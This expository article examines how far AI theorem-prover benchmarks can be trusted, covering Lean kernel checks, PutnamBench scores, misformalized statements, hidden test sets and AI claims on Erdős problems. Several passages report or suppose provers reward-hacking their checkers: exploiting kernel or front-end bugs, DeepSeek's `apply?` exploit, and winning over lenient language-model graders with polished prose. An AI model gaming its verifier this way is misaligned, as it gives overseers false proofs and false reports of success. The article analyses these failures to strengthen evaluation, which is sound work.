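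The organiser used AI tools to prepare many of the problems and typically dropped any that the prover Aristotle could solve with a single query. This makes the benchmark harder but, as the organiser acknowledges, puts Aristotle at a disadvantage. A rival that solves different problems will look better than it would on an unfiltered set.

Solvers receive a folder for each problem and write their proof in their own files. They may use Mathlib and a few other approved libraries, but must leave the trusted statement and the settings for comparator unchanged. The submission service evaluates each entry against a specific version of the benchmark and keeps an encrypted copy of the entry even if it fails, so the organisers could recheck old solutions after someone finds a new kernel bug.

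The problem statements and results are public, but solvers can keep their proof source private or schedule it for release two months after acceptance. If the source is already in a public repository, they must choose the scheduled release. Outsiders can recheck the released proofs but have to trust the harness for the rest. Developers can also tune their provers on the public statements, which comparator does not prevent.

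Some problems ask the solver to supply definitions as well as proofs. comparator's documentation requires an additional check in such cases, but lean-eval's score depends entirely on comparator. A problem author can reduce the risk of accepting a bad definition by requiring enough theorems about it. One problem asks for the Jacobian of a curve, an algebraic object built from the curve. The solver must also prove a property that leaves little freedom in choosing the definition, so a trivial one would not work. If a problem's conditions were weaker, someone would need to read the solution.

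In June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean FRO's leaderboard with 45 problems solved. In a later version, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads with 264. The benchmark accepts new problems over time, so these counts do not measure progress on a fixed set. The leaderboard ranks systems only by the number of problems solved, without adjusting for attempts or computing power. The organisers state that they do not judge whether the code is readable or reusable.

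### Will trained provers find kernel bugs?

AI systems can already find kernel bugs when people ask them to, and reinforcement learning might lead a prover to one without being asked. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, GasStationManager argued that a model that explores enough is likely to find any flaw in the checker that determines its reward. He worried that nobody would notice until the model was in use, when it could "prove" that an unsafe program was safe.

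Stricter checking removes the easier exploits, so a kernel bug may be the only way left to earn a reward on problems that a prover cannot solve legitimately. But training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. The August bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and Kumar's needed metaprogramming, so a prover that writes only ordinary proofs is unlikely to trigger them by chance. Developers could reduce that chance further by rejecting training files that use metaprogramming.

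The DeepSeek case shows the risk of relying on that restriction alone. Rute notes that people had believed a theorem could bypass the kernel only through metaprogramming, until DeepSeek's model did it with ordinary tactics. However, that bug was in the front end, and comparator's design guards against it.

Many provers may be able to get invalid proofs accepted without a kernel bug, because their developers train them with weaker checks. Bailey, nanoda's author, thought that rechecking everything a proof depends on was suitable for high-profile results but too slow for a training loop. If so, a model will encounter kernel bugs less often than the simpler exploits that Meituan found.

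After the August bugs, two specialists in formal methods made a public bet of $256 about AI-written proofs, with the money going to a charity that the winner chooses. One of them wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that claims a significant result and passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it.
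- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because of a subtle misformalization or because it exploits a bug in Lean.

The specialist who expects this to happen argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong financial reasons to train on Lean. He also questions whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the bugs it found or came across some through reward hacking. Lean FRO describes adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search, but it doesn't say how each bug was first found.

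His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but is betting that experts would spot the flaw quickly. Any forged proof that passes comparator leaves a text export that investigators can study without running the untrusted code. They can also convert suspicious definitions back into ordinary Lean source, which immediately produces an error for the Collatz "disproof". He worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, since language models can write far more code than people can read. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits.

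The bet will not settle whether trained provers find kernel bugs. The specialist who expects a flawed proof could win because of a misformalization rather than a kernel bug. He could lose even if a prover exploited the kernel throughout its training, as long as its developers kept the proofs private or experts exposed the published ones within two days. Developers could provide more direct evidence by saving the proofs that earned rewards during training and rechecking them whenever someone fixes a kernel bug.

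## PutnamBench, new exams and hidden test sets

Even a bug-free kernel cannot show whether a prover would do as well on problems its developers had never seen. miniF2F is a poor test of this, partly because its repository contained many of the proofs. The maintainers of PutnamBench, the benchmark on which DeepSeek's small model used the `apply?` exploit, have tried to keep formal proofs of its problems from becoming public.

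### A benchmark without published proofs

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is a yearly exam for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. The median score is usually zero out of 120. A team at the University of Texas at Austin created *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) by translating 640 Putnam problems into Lean by hand. The team has since added later exams, and the Lean version now has 672 problems.

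When Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench* on the Lean forum, he said the team had left out all proofs to reduce leakage into language models. In an early version of the *PutnamBench* instructions, the team also asked people not to write formal proofs of the problems at all, and told developers not to post proofs publicly when they reported a score.

This policy makes outside checks harder because readers have to rely on the maintainers when developers keep their proofs private. The maintainers accept a result only if a paper describes the method. Tsoukalas said in Jiang's discussion that he asks for the proofs and validates them before adding a prover to the leaderboard. The maintainers have used SafeVerify for some submissions. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers, who writes Lean versions of olympiad problems, asked whether validation also covered the formal statements, which it did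 in DeepSeek's case.

Formal proofs of *PutnamBench* problems exist, although the project's website describes direct contamination as impossible because nobody has written any. The same page includes a complete Lean proof of a 1988 problem, which asks contestants to show that every composite number ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive. GPT-4o chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and Lean's automatic tactics completed the proof. By August 2026 one company had formal proofs of all 672 problems, and it could train its next prover on them even if it never publishes them.

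English solutions to Putnam problems have circulated for decades, and they contain the ideas that a formal proof needs. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati and colleagues compared language models on original Putnam problems and altered versions of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points less on the altered versions. The other 18 models also did worse. The researchers suspect memorisation, and the old problems were clearly not new to these models. The size of the drop does not carry over to today's Lean provers, because the study scored final answers in English and tested models that are now old.

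### Faulty statements and supplied answers

Less than half an hour after the announcement, Lean user David Renshaw found a suspicious statement in one of the paper's own examples. The translators had written a definition as the default value of an argument. A small example shows why this fails:

```
theorem t (n : Nat := 2) : n = 2 := by sorry
```

The default value 2 matters only when someone uses the theorem without supplying n. A proof must still cover every n, so the statement is false. Eric Wieser found another problem in which the translators had measured a triangle in three-dimensional space by its volume, which is zero. He also warned that Lean treats some undeclared names as new variables, which had changed the meaning of a handful of statements.

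About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench stores the answer separately, so developers can either supply it to the prover or make the prover find it. In the first evaluations, Tsoukalas and colleagues supplied it. They acknowledge on their website that this can make a problem drastically easier, since finding the answer may be the hardest part. A score with supplied answers therefore doesn't show how many of the original exam problems a prover could solve.

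### From one problem to 672

At the launch in July 2024, the methods the team tried together solved one of the 640 Lean problems. The table shows later results. Tsoukalas reported the first of these, and most of the others come from *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a prover from the Chinese company ByteDance. The last three come from successive versions of a web page by the company Logical Intelligence, starting with *Aleph prover* (2025).

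| Prover | Solved | Share | Budget or cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 | 1.2% | 4,096 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 7.1% | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 13.0% | 64 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 331 | 50.4% | 18 H20-days |
| AlphaProof | – | 56.1% | 500 TPU-days |
| Hilbert | 462 | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 | 87.9% | 10 H20-days |
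| Aleph, December 2025 | 637 | 94.8% | $54 on average |
| Aleph, January 2026 | 668 | 99.4% | $68 on average |
| Aleph, August 2026 | 672 | 100% | $74 on average |

An H20-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip, and a TPU-day is the same on one of Google's AI chips. At 10 H20-days per problem, a run over 660 problems takes 6,600 H20-days, or about 18 years on a single chip. The benchmark grew from 657 to 672 problems over the period, so the percentages are calculated from slightly different totals.

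Nobody can convert these budgets exactly. Xue (2026) asked in the forum discussion *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* what pass@k meant on the leaderboard. Jason Rute replied that some developers count complete runs of a system, even if one run calls a language model thousands of times, while others count every call. Hilbert and Aleph work in similar ways and are both expensive, but the leaderboard lists very different values of k for them. Even the number of calls is misleading, because some models write far more text per call than others.

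Aleph's final score also came from spending more on the hardest problems. Logical Intelligence first set a limit of $100 per problem, then reran the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000, and finished the last few with up to $500 more each. The most expensive problem cost $1,468.74 and the whole set $49,713.80. These figures are useful to someone who needs a particular theorem proved, but the 100% score does not show how many problems Aleph would solve on a fixed budget.

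The benchmark also changed while Aleph was being evaluated on it. Aleph was given the problems in English as well as in Lean, and it proposed corrections to 28 Lean statements that did not match the English. Staff at Logical Intelligence checked each correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all. In an earlier announcement, the company said that Aleph had given counterexamples to 15 statements. No prover could legitimately have proved those 15, about 2% of the benchmark, in their original form.

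Myers had suspected such errors in a forum discussion, Zheng (2025), *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, where he wondered whether the problems that no AI could solve were misformalized. Checking unsolved problems is a good way to find impossible statements, but it misses statements that are too easy, because provers solve them. Tsoukalas found DeepSeek's two easy statements only by comparing them with the original problems. The score of 672 could therefore still include problems that were solved because their formal statements were too easy.

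### Tuning on PutnamBench

Tsoukalas proposed splitting PutnamBench by year, with older problems for development and newer ones for testing, and accepting only results that used the split. The website still invites suggestions for such a split, and developers report scores on the whole set.

ByteDance's researchers used 200 PutnamBench problems to compare versions of Seed-Prover 1.5 during training, then tested the best one on all 660 problems, including those 200. For a rough estimate of how much this could have raised the score, suppose they compared ten versions that would each solve 50% of such problems in the long run. If the results were independent, the best of the ten would score about 5.4 points too high on the 200 problems, which adds 1.6 points to the overall score. The real effect was probably smaller, because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems. It cannot explain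 much of the rise from 50.4% to 87.9%.

The researchers may also have made other design decisions with PutnamBench in mind, which the calculation does not cover. A new exam tests all of these decisions together.

### Results on new exams

The table lists results from the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) of 2025 and 2026 and the Putnam exam of December 2025.

| Exam | System | Problems solved | Who or what checked the answers |
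|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Harmonic's model | 5 of 6, in Lean | Lean |
| IMO 2025 | Google's Gemini | 5 of 6, in prose | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's model | 5 of 6, in prose | Graders outside the official process |
| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12, in Lean | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 12 of 12, in Lean | Lean and SafeVerify |
| IMO 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 6 of 6 | IMO organisers |
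| IMO 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 6 of 6 | AI agents based on Claude |

Seed-Prover 1.5's result on the 2025 Putnam exam is the best test of a PutnamBench score. The exam took place on 6 December, and ByteDance announced the result less than two weeks later, so the prover had little opportunity to learn from published solutions. It worked on the problems in parallel. Six problems took at most three hours each, the time contestants get for a session of six, and the slowest took nine hours.

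If Seed-Prover 1.5 had an 87.9% chance of solving each new problem, as on PutnamBench, it would solve at least 11 of 12 about 56% of the time. If the true rate were 70%, this would happen about 8.5% of the time, and at 50% only 0.3%. The result is therefore consistent with the benchmark score and, although twelve problems is a small sample, makes a true rate as low as 50% very unlikely.

The comparison isn't quite even. ByteDance allowed up to 40 H20-days per problem on the exam, four times the PutnamBench limit. Using all 40 within nine hours takes more than 100 H20 chips for a single problem. On PutnamBench, the prover kept solving more problems as ByteDance used more compute, so the higher limit probably helped. But ByteDance's researchers consider PutnamBench easier on average than the 2024 exam. If the 2025 exam was also harder than PutnamBench, that would offset some of the advantage.

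Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its prover solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes and seven million tokens, and its proof is 652 lines long. Eight is the right count for comparing the prover with human contestants, while all twelve are relevant to what it can eventually prove.

New exams can be misformalized as easily as old ones, and it is unclear who wrote the Lean statements for either Putnam entry. Neither company claims that the competition's organisers confirmed its result.

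Myers tried to prevent this at the 2025 IMO by publishing unofficial Lean versions of the problems on 16 July and urging all teams to use one shared version (Myers, 2025, *IMO 2025 problem statements*). He wrote that teams that didn't would deserve criticism for making their results hard to compare. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Harmonic published Lean proofs for five of the six problems and ByteDance solved four, but people had to rewrite the questions to suit the systems.

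ByteDance later tested Seed-Prover 1.5 on the same IMO and reported five solutions, with 20 H20-days per problem. The paper rules out data leakage for this exam too, but the problems and Harmonic's Lean proofs had been public for five months by the time ByteDance announced the result. In Zheng's discussion, Myers noted that a separate geometry program had solved one problem, apparently without a Lean proof. Three of the other four took 5, 8 and 16.5 hours, the longest being a combinatorics problem, whereas contestants have 4.5 hours for a day's three problems. AlphaProof has a similar record. Kevin Buzzard pointed out that only three of the four problems Google solved at the 2024 IMO were solved in Lean.

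The organisers' involvement in these contests varied. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said that about two months earlier the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the 2025 contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. IMO coordinators certified Google's prose solutions, but OpenAI seems not to have taken part officially.

For the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu's statement that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. The IMO's organisers graded the solutions from Huawei and Xiaohongshu and gave both perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Deedy Das, a partner at an investment firm, ran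 the other four models himself, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that many news reports treated all six results as equivalent. None of the six systems appears in the PutnamBench table, so the 2026 contest provides little evidence about whether PutnamBench scores carry over to new problems.

New exams can remain useful after systems solve every problem. In the discussion *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, started by Zhao (2026), Myers suggested running a system on each problem many times and comparing how long it takes and which approaches it finds. Researchers could then compare the results with the range of human solutions. One of AxiomProver's solutions was so geometric that the company's mathematicians had to sketch the figure to follow it, although the prover had found the solution without drawing one.

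### How long a date-based split stays clean

Two competitions a year provide few new problems. miniCTX, by Hu and colleagues, instead collects theorems from Lean projects and textbooks and records when each theorem entered its project. A tester can then select only theorems newer than a model's training data.

Such a split is clean only for models trained before its date. If somebody adds a theorem to a public project in March 2024, it cannot be in training data that end in December 2023. The GitHub data used to train a model a year later may include both the theorem and its proof, because Lean projects publish them together. The split may therefore stay clean only until the next generation of models, and testers must keep replacing its problems.

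The relevant date can also be hard to establish. A prover built on another company's language model may have seen data from any stage of either company's training, so the relevant date is the latest of those. If the prover can search the web during the test, a training date gives no protection. A new Lean file may also contain a theorem that has been in textbooks for fifty years, in which case only the formalization is new.

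*Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, combines new problems with restricted access. The benchmark has 110 formal statements, most of them theorems from Wikipedia that the researchers could not find already formalized in Lean. They restrict public release so that automated programs cannot collect the problems, and they plan to add 20 statements every six months. A 60% score on 20 problems has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a single batch would reveal only large differences between provers.

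Theorems without formal proofs are the safest from contamination but harder to check. Cao and colleagues have complete proofs for 41 of their statements. The proofs of the other 69 still have gaps, so nobody has yet shown that those statements can be proved in Lean as written. The researchers ran a language-model agent on the problems and corrected statements when its failures revealed errors. They also clarified the English proofs where the agent got stuck, which may favour similar agents in the part of the benchmark that supplies those proofs.

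### What a hidden test set reveals

A hidden test set stays useful longer because developers never see the problems. They submit a system, the organisers run it, and the developers learn only its score. But each score reveals a little about the hidden set, and developers who submit many times can exploit this.

The risk is easiest to see in a contest to label pictures as "cat" or "dog". A contestant who changes one label and submits again learns from the new score whether that label was correct. A faster attack uses random guesses. The contestant submits k sets of random labels for n hidden pictures, reverses every label in each set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote for each picture. Each set now agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. For k well below n, the expected score is about

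$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 4,000 pictures and 400 submissions, the contestant scores about 60% without looking at any of the pictures, but the same method would score 50% on new ones.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their mechanism shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's best displayed score by a clear margin. If s is the true score of submission number t on the hidden set and b is the displayed score, the rule is

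$$b_t = \begin{cases} [s_t]_\eta & \text{if } s_t > b_{t-1} + \eta \\ b_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where η is the margin and the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of η.

Suppose the margin is five percentage points. The first random guess scores about 50%, and the contestant sees 50%. Random scores on 4,000 pictures have a standard error of only 0.8 points, so practically none of the other 399 guesses will exceed 55%. The contestant sees 50% every time and so cannot identify the guesses that were slightly better than chance and combine them.

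The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, here at most 20, however many submissions the contestant makes. This limits the number of different histories of feedback that a contestant could see, and therefore how closely later submissions can adapt to the hidden set. Blum and Hardt use this to show that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score stays close to the best submission's true performance on new data. Leaving out constant factors, the error is at most about

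$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

with high probability. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so even thousands of them do little harm if the hidden set is large.

### Hidden problems for provers

The guessing attack does not work on theorems because a random string of text is almost never a valid proof. A contestant who submits random strings almost always scores zero and learns nothing. A developer who hears that a prover failed on hidden problem 17 still has no proof of that problem. However, a developer could use the score to test an exploit, by submitting a suspicious output and seeing whether the harness accepts it.

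The main risk with a hidden test set is that developers tune their provers to its scores. A developer can submit a hundred versions of a prover and keep the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck, as with Vampire's strategies. Results for individual problems would make tuning easier, because the developer could combine versions that solve different problems and so fit a strategy schedule to the test set without reading it. Organisers can reduce this risk by reporting only the total score and limiting the number of submissions.

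The Ladder would also help by hiding small differences between versions, but its guarantee is weak for test sets as small as most Lean benchmarks. With 250 hidden theorems and 100 submissions, its error bound is about 34 percentage points, even without the constant factors. A second hidden set, used once after developers have chosen their final versions, is more useful. The drop from the first score to the second shows how much the developers had fitted the first set.

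CASC is a proof contest of this kind, but without separate scores for its old and new problems, outsiders cannot tell how much results differ between them. The closest substitute is a comparison of Seed-Prover 1.5's results, which were no worse on the new Putnam exam than on PutnamBench. However, the prover used more compute on the exam, which had only 12 problems.

Running such a contest for language-model provers would be expensive. To keep the problems secret, the organisers would have to run every prover on their own computers. One submission on 250 problems would take 2,500 H20-days at Seed-Prover 1.5's budget. Many companies keep their models private and would probably ask to run the test themselves, so the organisers would have to send them the problem statements. The organisers could then no longer rely on the problems being secret and would need new ones for the next contest, as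 the IMO does.

### Prose proofs and their graders

Provers that write in ordinary language don't have to translate their proofs into Lean, but no kernel checks those proofs. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes how carefully people check proofs at the IMO. Coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and discuss scripts with one another to keep marks consistent. At the 2025 closing party, however, company representatives walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to judge AI solutions on the spot. The coordinator also says there were no formal rules for AI participation.

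Expert grading is slow, so researchers often use language models as graders. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) summarises QEDBench, a benchmark that used more than 1,000 hours of expert grading to test how reliably models grade university-level proofs. The models were lenient and rewarded proofs that looked authoritative, with polished mathematical typesetting, over correct ones. Changing the models' instructions did not solve the problem.

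A prover trained against such a grader could earn reward by learning to write convincing prose. This would be harder to notice than a Lean exploit, because there is no stricter program to run afterwards. The four perfect scores in Das's test of the 2026 IMO problems depend on graders of this kind. Those graders were based on Claude, and one of the models they graded came from Anthropic, Claude's developer. The scores may well be right, but experts would have to read the proofs to confirm them.

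Miranda argues that researchers should stop grading prose proofs and have AI systems write proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel can then check every step, and a person or model only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Aleph's PutnamBench proofs average 924 lines, while the statements are typically a few lines long.

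One part of ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 breaks a theorem into lemmas, and a language model grades the plan. During training, the plan earns a reward of 1 if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure and the grader scores it at least 0.7. Otherwise it gets −1. If the grader wrongly approves a false lemma, the prover wastes time on it, but Lean will not accept a finished proof that depends on it.

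A judge that checks only the statement still does the hardest part of the check, and it can make mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues found that a model was also lenient when judging miniF2F translations, so people still have to read the statements.

Lean's check is free, as Miranda describes it, only once somebody has a formal proof, and writing one can take much more work than writing the argument in prose. ByteDance's researchers compare DeepSeek's prose model, which scored almost perfectly on the 2024 Putnam, with AlphaProof, which solved only 56% of PutnamBench using about 500 TPU-days per problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aleph have since narrowed that gap for competition problems. Lean also gives no partial credit, whereas an IMO marker can award some of the seven points for an incomplete proof.

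Research mathematics is further from Miranda's ideal because Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks many of the definitions it needs. In December 2025 Buzzard wrote that he could only just state the main result of his PhD thesis in Lean, thirty years after writing the thesis. Lean was still far from being able to state the main intermediate results in the proof.

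## Erdős problems as named targets

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, many about whole numbers, sets and graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Unlike the problems in Buzzard's thesis, many of these can be stated using definitions already in Mathlib, so developers can try their provers on questions that nobody has answered.

Open problems can avoid the worst faults of benchmarks only if they really are unsolved and their formal statements match what Erdős meant to ask. If no proof exists, none can be in the training data. Even when both conditions hold, the number of solved problems is a poor measure of ability unless people also count the failures.

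The mathematician Thomas Bloom started erdosproblems.com in 2023 as a list for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he added a comment section in August 2025, and a community of professionals, students and hobbyists formed around it. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University told the magazine that AI companies had realised that a single public list could serve as a benchmark.

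Thomas Bloom did not design his Erdős problems website as a benchmark. Some of the problems are central to their fields, while others are passing remarks that nobody had looked at for decades, and a claim to have "solved an Erdős problem" can refer to either kind.

### Problem 124

Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64, then 1, 7, 49. Can you write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once? Problem 124 asks this for any different bases of at least 3 that satisfy

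$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

For 3, 4 and 7 the left side is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

Erdős published two versions of the problem. The harder one, in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, allows the sums to use only powers with exponent at least a given number k. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, since sums of powers of even bases, for example, would all be even. Erdős left out both conditions in two 1997 problem collections, so the later version, read literally, allows every power, including 1.

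That makes the problem easy. In increasing order, with repeats, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Suppose the entries so far add up to S and their sums reach every whole number from 0 to S. If the next entry u is at most S + 1, adding it extends the range to S + u without a gap. This is the idea behind Brown's criterion, and it remains only to check that each new entry satisfies this bound.

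For a base d, the entries already used are 1, d, d² and so on up to some power, and the next power, d^m, is at least u. Their sum is

$$\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ge\frac{u-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives S ≥ u − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So u is at most S + 1, and the sums reach every positive whole number.

The same argument fails for the 1996 version. If the powers start at exponent k, each base contributes a fixed amount less than before, and gaps can appear. With k = 1 and the bases 3, 4 and 7, the sums miss 1, 2, 5 and 6. A proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop.

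In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. Within hours it found a proof of the easier version and wrote it in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev as saying, "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute". Alexeev wrote more cautiously that he believed the Lean statement was a faithful version of a strengthening of the problem on Bloom's page.

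Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 124 on the Lean forum on 30 November. Buzzard replied that before everyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the formal statement, and someone should check the literature for an existing solution. About two and a half hours later, Bloom answered that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in print, but did not appear to resolve the harder version. He compared the difficulty to that of a competition problem and said he would not be surprised if the question had appeared in a competition, in which case the training data could have included a solution.

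Some people had stressed that the problem had been open for about thirty years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried it in that time. He himself had only copied it onto the site and moved on.

Whether this counts as a misformalization depends on which text is the original. The Lean statement matched the question in the 1997 collections but not the one in the 1996 paper, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the later version. Comparing the Lean statement with the English on the website would not have revealed the difference. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat faults in the source as a separate category because even a perfect translation cannot repair them.

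### Provers as detectors of faulty statements

Nobody seems to have noticed how easy the later version of Problem 124 was until Aristotle solved it. A prover can therefore help test the problem list. If it quickly proves or refutes something that experts consider hard, someone should reread the statement before announcing a result. Logical Intelligence used its prover this way on PutnamBench.

Using a prover to flag faulty formal statements works only if the fault makes the statement easy to prove or disprove. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, excludes a formal version of Vaught's conjecture that a prover would probably not have flagged. The conjecture concerns how many essentially different countable structures can satisfy a set of axioms. In the rejected version, this number is either at most countable or equal to the number of real numbers.

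The continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between those of the integers and the real numbers, immediately implies the formal statement. But the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. A prover therefore could not use it to prove the formal statement, and could never refute that statement, even if the conjecture that logicians have in mind is false. Repeated failures would have looked like evidence that the problem was hard, but a review of the statements found the fault.

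### Solutions that already existed

A problem marked as open may have had a published solution for decades. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and the executive withdrew the claim. The literature search was still useful because it showed that language models could find forgotten papers.

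According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the search had started when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site one evening that October and noticed Problem 339, which seemed too straightforward to still be open.

People make the same mistake without AI. Around the same time, mathematicians found a counterexample to an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize. While writing it up, they discovered that a paper published before Erdős took an interest in the question already contained a counterexample. Other papers had cited it, but everyone had forgotten that it settled the problem.

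On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at the University of Cambridge, posted a solution to Problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours another user found a solution in a paper Erdős had published in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

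In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported results that give a rough idea of how common old solutions are. The team ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, solved four, and found existing solutions to nine more. More than two-thirds of the 13 problems it could remove from the open list had therefore already been solved.

Lean cannot show whether a proof is new, because it checks only whether the proof is valid. Even when a search finds no earlier solution, the training data may have contained a very similar argument. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes Problem 281, which the mathematician Terence Tao called perhaps the clearest case so far of AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, though Tao found its proof rather different from them.

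### Counting successes and failures

Tao, who maintains a public summary of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, described a trade-off in January 2026 between how much of the work AI did and how difficult or new the solution was. When AI worked alone, the proofs were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and in many cases someone later found a similar result in the literature. In other cases, AI improved an existing solution, or people and AI tools worked out a moderately difficult one together. The hardest papers were mostly by people, who used AI for side tasks such as code and references. A simple count of AI contributions gives all of these the same weight.

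In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

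Tao also warned that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones spread quickly. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven showed a success rate of 1 to 2% for AI attempts, with successes concentrated among easier problems. At 1.5%, one attempt at each of 650 open problems would still produce about ten solutions. Someone who saw only the announcements would not know about the roughly 640 failures.

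On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means that a model claimed a solution, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. Recording failures provides the otherwise missing count of attempts needed to calculate a success rate, but someone must still check the claimed solutions.

Success rates are also hard to compare over time, as they are at CASC, because the easy problems are solved first and the same prover will do worse on those still open. The number of solved problems can rise because more people are trying, even if no prover has improved.

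Even a count of resolved problems can mislead if it counts formal statements instead. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that some covered only part or a variant of a problem. Four of the seven problems were clearly resolved. Two others remain open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant.

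The first part of the seventh, Problem 741, uses the ambiguous word "density", which roughly means the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. That share may keep fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish an exact density from an upper and a lower one. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remains open. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved.

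### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Tao repeated his criticism in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Nobody knew how many problems AI companies had attempted, how much they had spent or how much help people had given. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to answer these questions for one set of problems. Epoch AI released it on 1 September 2026.

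From the 652 open problems, Bloom chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult, and for which a solution by a person would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 formal statements covering 65 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and report results for all of it, so nobody can leave out the failures. Each model gets one attempt per statement. The attempt ends when the model settles the statement, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. The model may use a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but has no internet access.

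A model can score by proving either the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair test. Other benchmarks of open problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, which a program can check. A model cannot score on such a problem if the object does not exist. The designers of one of these benchmarks estimate that 10 to 40% of their problems are unsolvable. A FrontierMath Erdős problem could be unsolvable too, but only if Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

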